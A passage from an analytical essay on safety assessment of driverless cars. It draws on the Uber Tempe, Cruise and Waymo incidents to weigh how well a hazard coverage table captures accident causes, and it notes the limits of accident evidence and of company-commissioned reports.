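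The Tempe crash is also good evidence about the assumptions one team makes about another's work. The braking design relied on an attentive operator, but Uber rarely checked whether operators were paying attention, and about five months before the crash it replaced its two-person crews with single operators. Uber also trained operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road away from marked crossings, but its software had no provision for pedestrians crossing there. The Waymo recall describes a similar conflict between two parts of the software, but it doesn't show whether different teams were responsible.

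The training with dummies also shows that a specification can omit a situation that people in the company know about. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing mid-road. Developers could have found this gap by comparing the specification with the training material, without any method for discovering unknown situations.

Other cases are less clear. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). Another recall concerned cars that could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed, also according to NHTSA. The specification may have omitted these situations, or the software may have failed to meet an existing requirement. The specification clearly covered school buses, since Waymo's software had rules for them.

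Only the Cruise crash supports a finding about behaviour after a first collision. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California, and caused minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that NHTSA is examining the company's response after the impact, so this case doesn't yet support a finding. The severe injury in the Cruise crash is enough reason to add a row for post-collision behaviour to a coverage table, but one case isn't enough to estimate how common the problem is.

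Weak organisational control is well documented in the Tempe case, but less so in the other two. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* adds that staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it aloud, even though transmission problems kept some regulators from seeing it. The incomplete disclosure came after the injury and so did not cause it, but it left regulators without information they needed to judge whether other Cruise cars were safe. Waymo's continued violations raise the question of how widely the company searched for other causes, which the investigations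 have not yet resolved.

A "safety management" row would add little to a coverage table, because poor management can leave the risks in any other row uncontrolled. Naming a responsible person in every row is more useful, but the assessor also has to check that this person has enough time and independence. At Uber, for example, every row could have named the head of operations, who was also responsible for running the tests.

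### What accident evidence can't settle

These causes are much easier to sort now than they would have been to find before the accidents. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. An analyst with this record would have had more reason to worry about rear-end collisions than about striking a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle.

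The sorting also overstates how well the lists cover the findings. The rule that erased the woman's track fits on the functional-safety list because the list includes software design mistakes in general. Almost any programming error would fit that entry, and it wouldn't have prompted anyone to examine the tracker. For a fairer test, an assessor who hasn't read the accident report could build a coverage table for the same type of car, and a second person could then count how many of the report's findings have a specific row.

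Investigated accidents are also a selected sample. Cameras on Austin's buses record cars that pass illegally, but many other mistakes by driverless cars leave no record unless somebody is hurt. According to School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district reported thousands of violations in one school year, and officials said human drivers committed the vast majority. The Waymo incidents therefore show that certain causes exist, but not whether Waymo's cars pass buses more often than human drivers do.

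None of the 12 findings is a random hardware failure. Such failures may matter little in automated cars, or functional safety may control them so well that they rarely lead to an accident. Three cases can't show which explanation is right, so they give no reason to drop the rows on relays and brakes. All three involve cars on American roads, and the results may differ for factory robots or medical devices.

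Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cruise commissioned both investigations of its crash, and Koopman (2024) notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, whose report leaves out GM's internal discussions. In its recall report, Waymo attributes the school-bus problem to software it deployed widely in mid-September 2025. But Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May. Any that happened before the new software was in use must have had another cause.

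Even a coverage table with the right rows can't show whether people do the work properly. Uber banned phones, installed cameras facing the operators and set penalties for violations. In less than a year it caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. As documented, these measures could earn grade 3 for operator distraction. But supervisors usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. An assessor who asked how often supervisors made spot checks would have found the weakness, because Uber had no record of how often they did.
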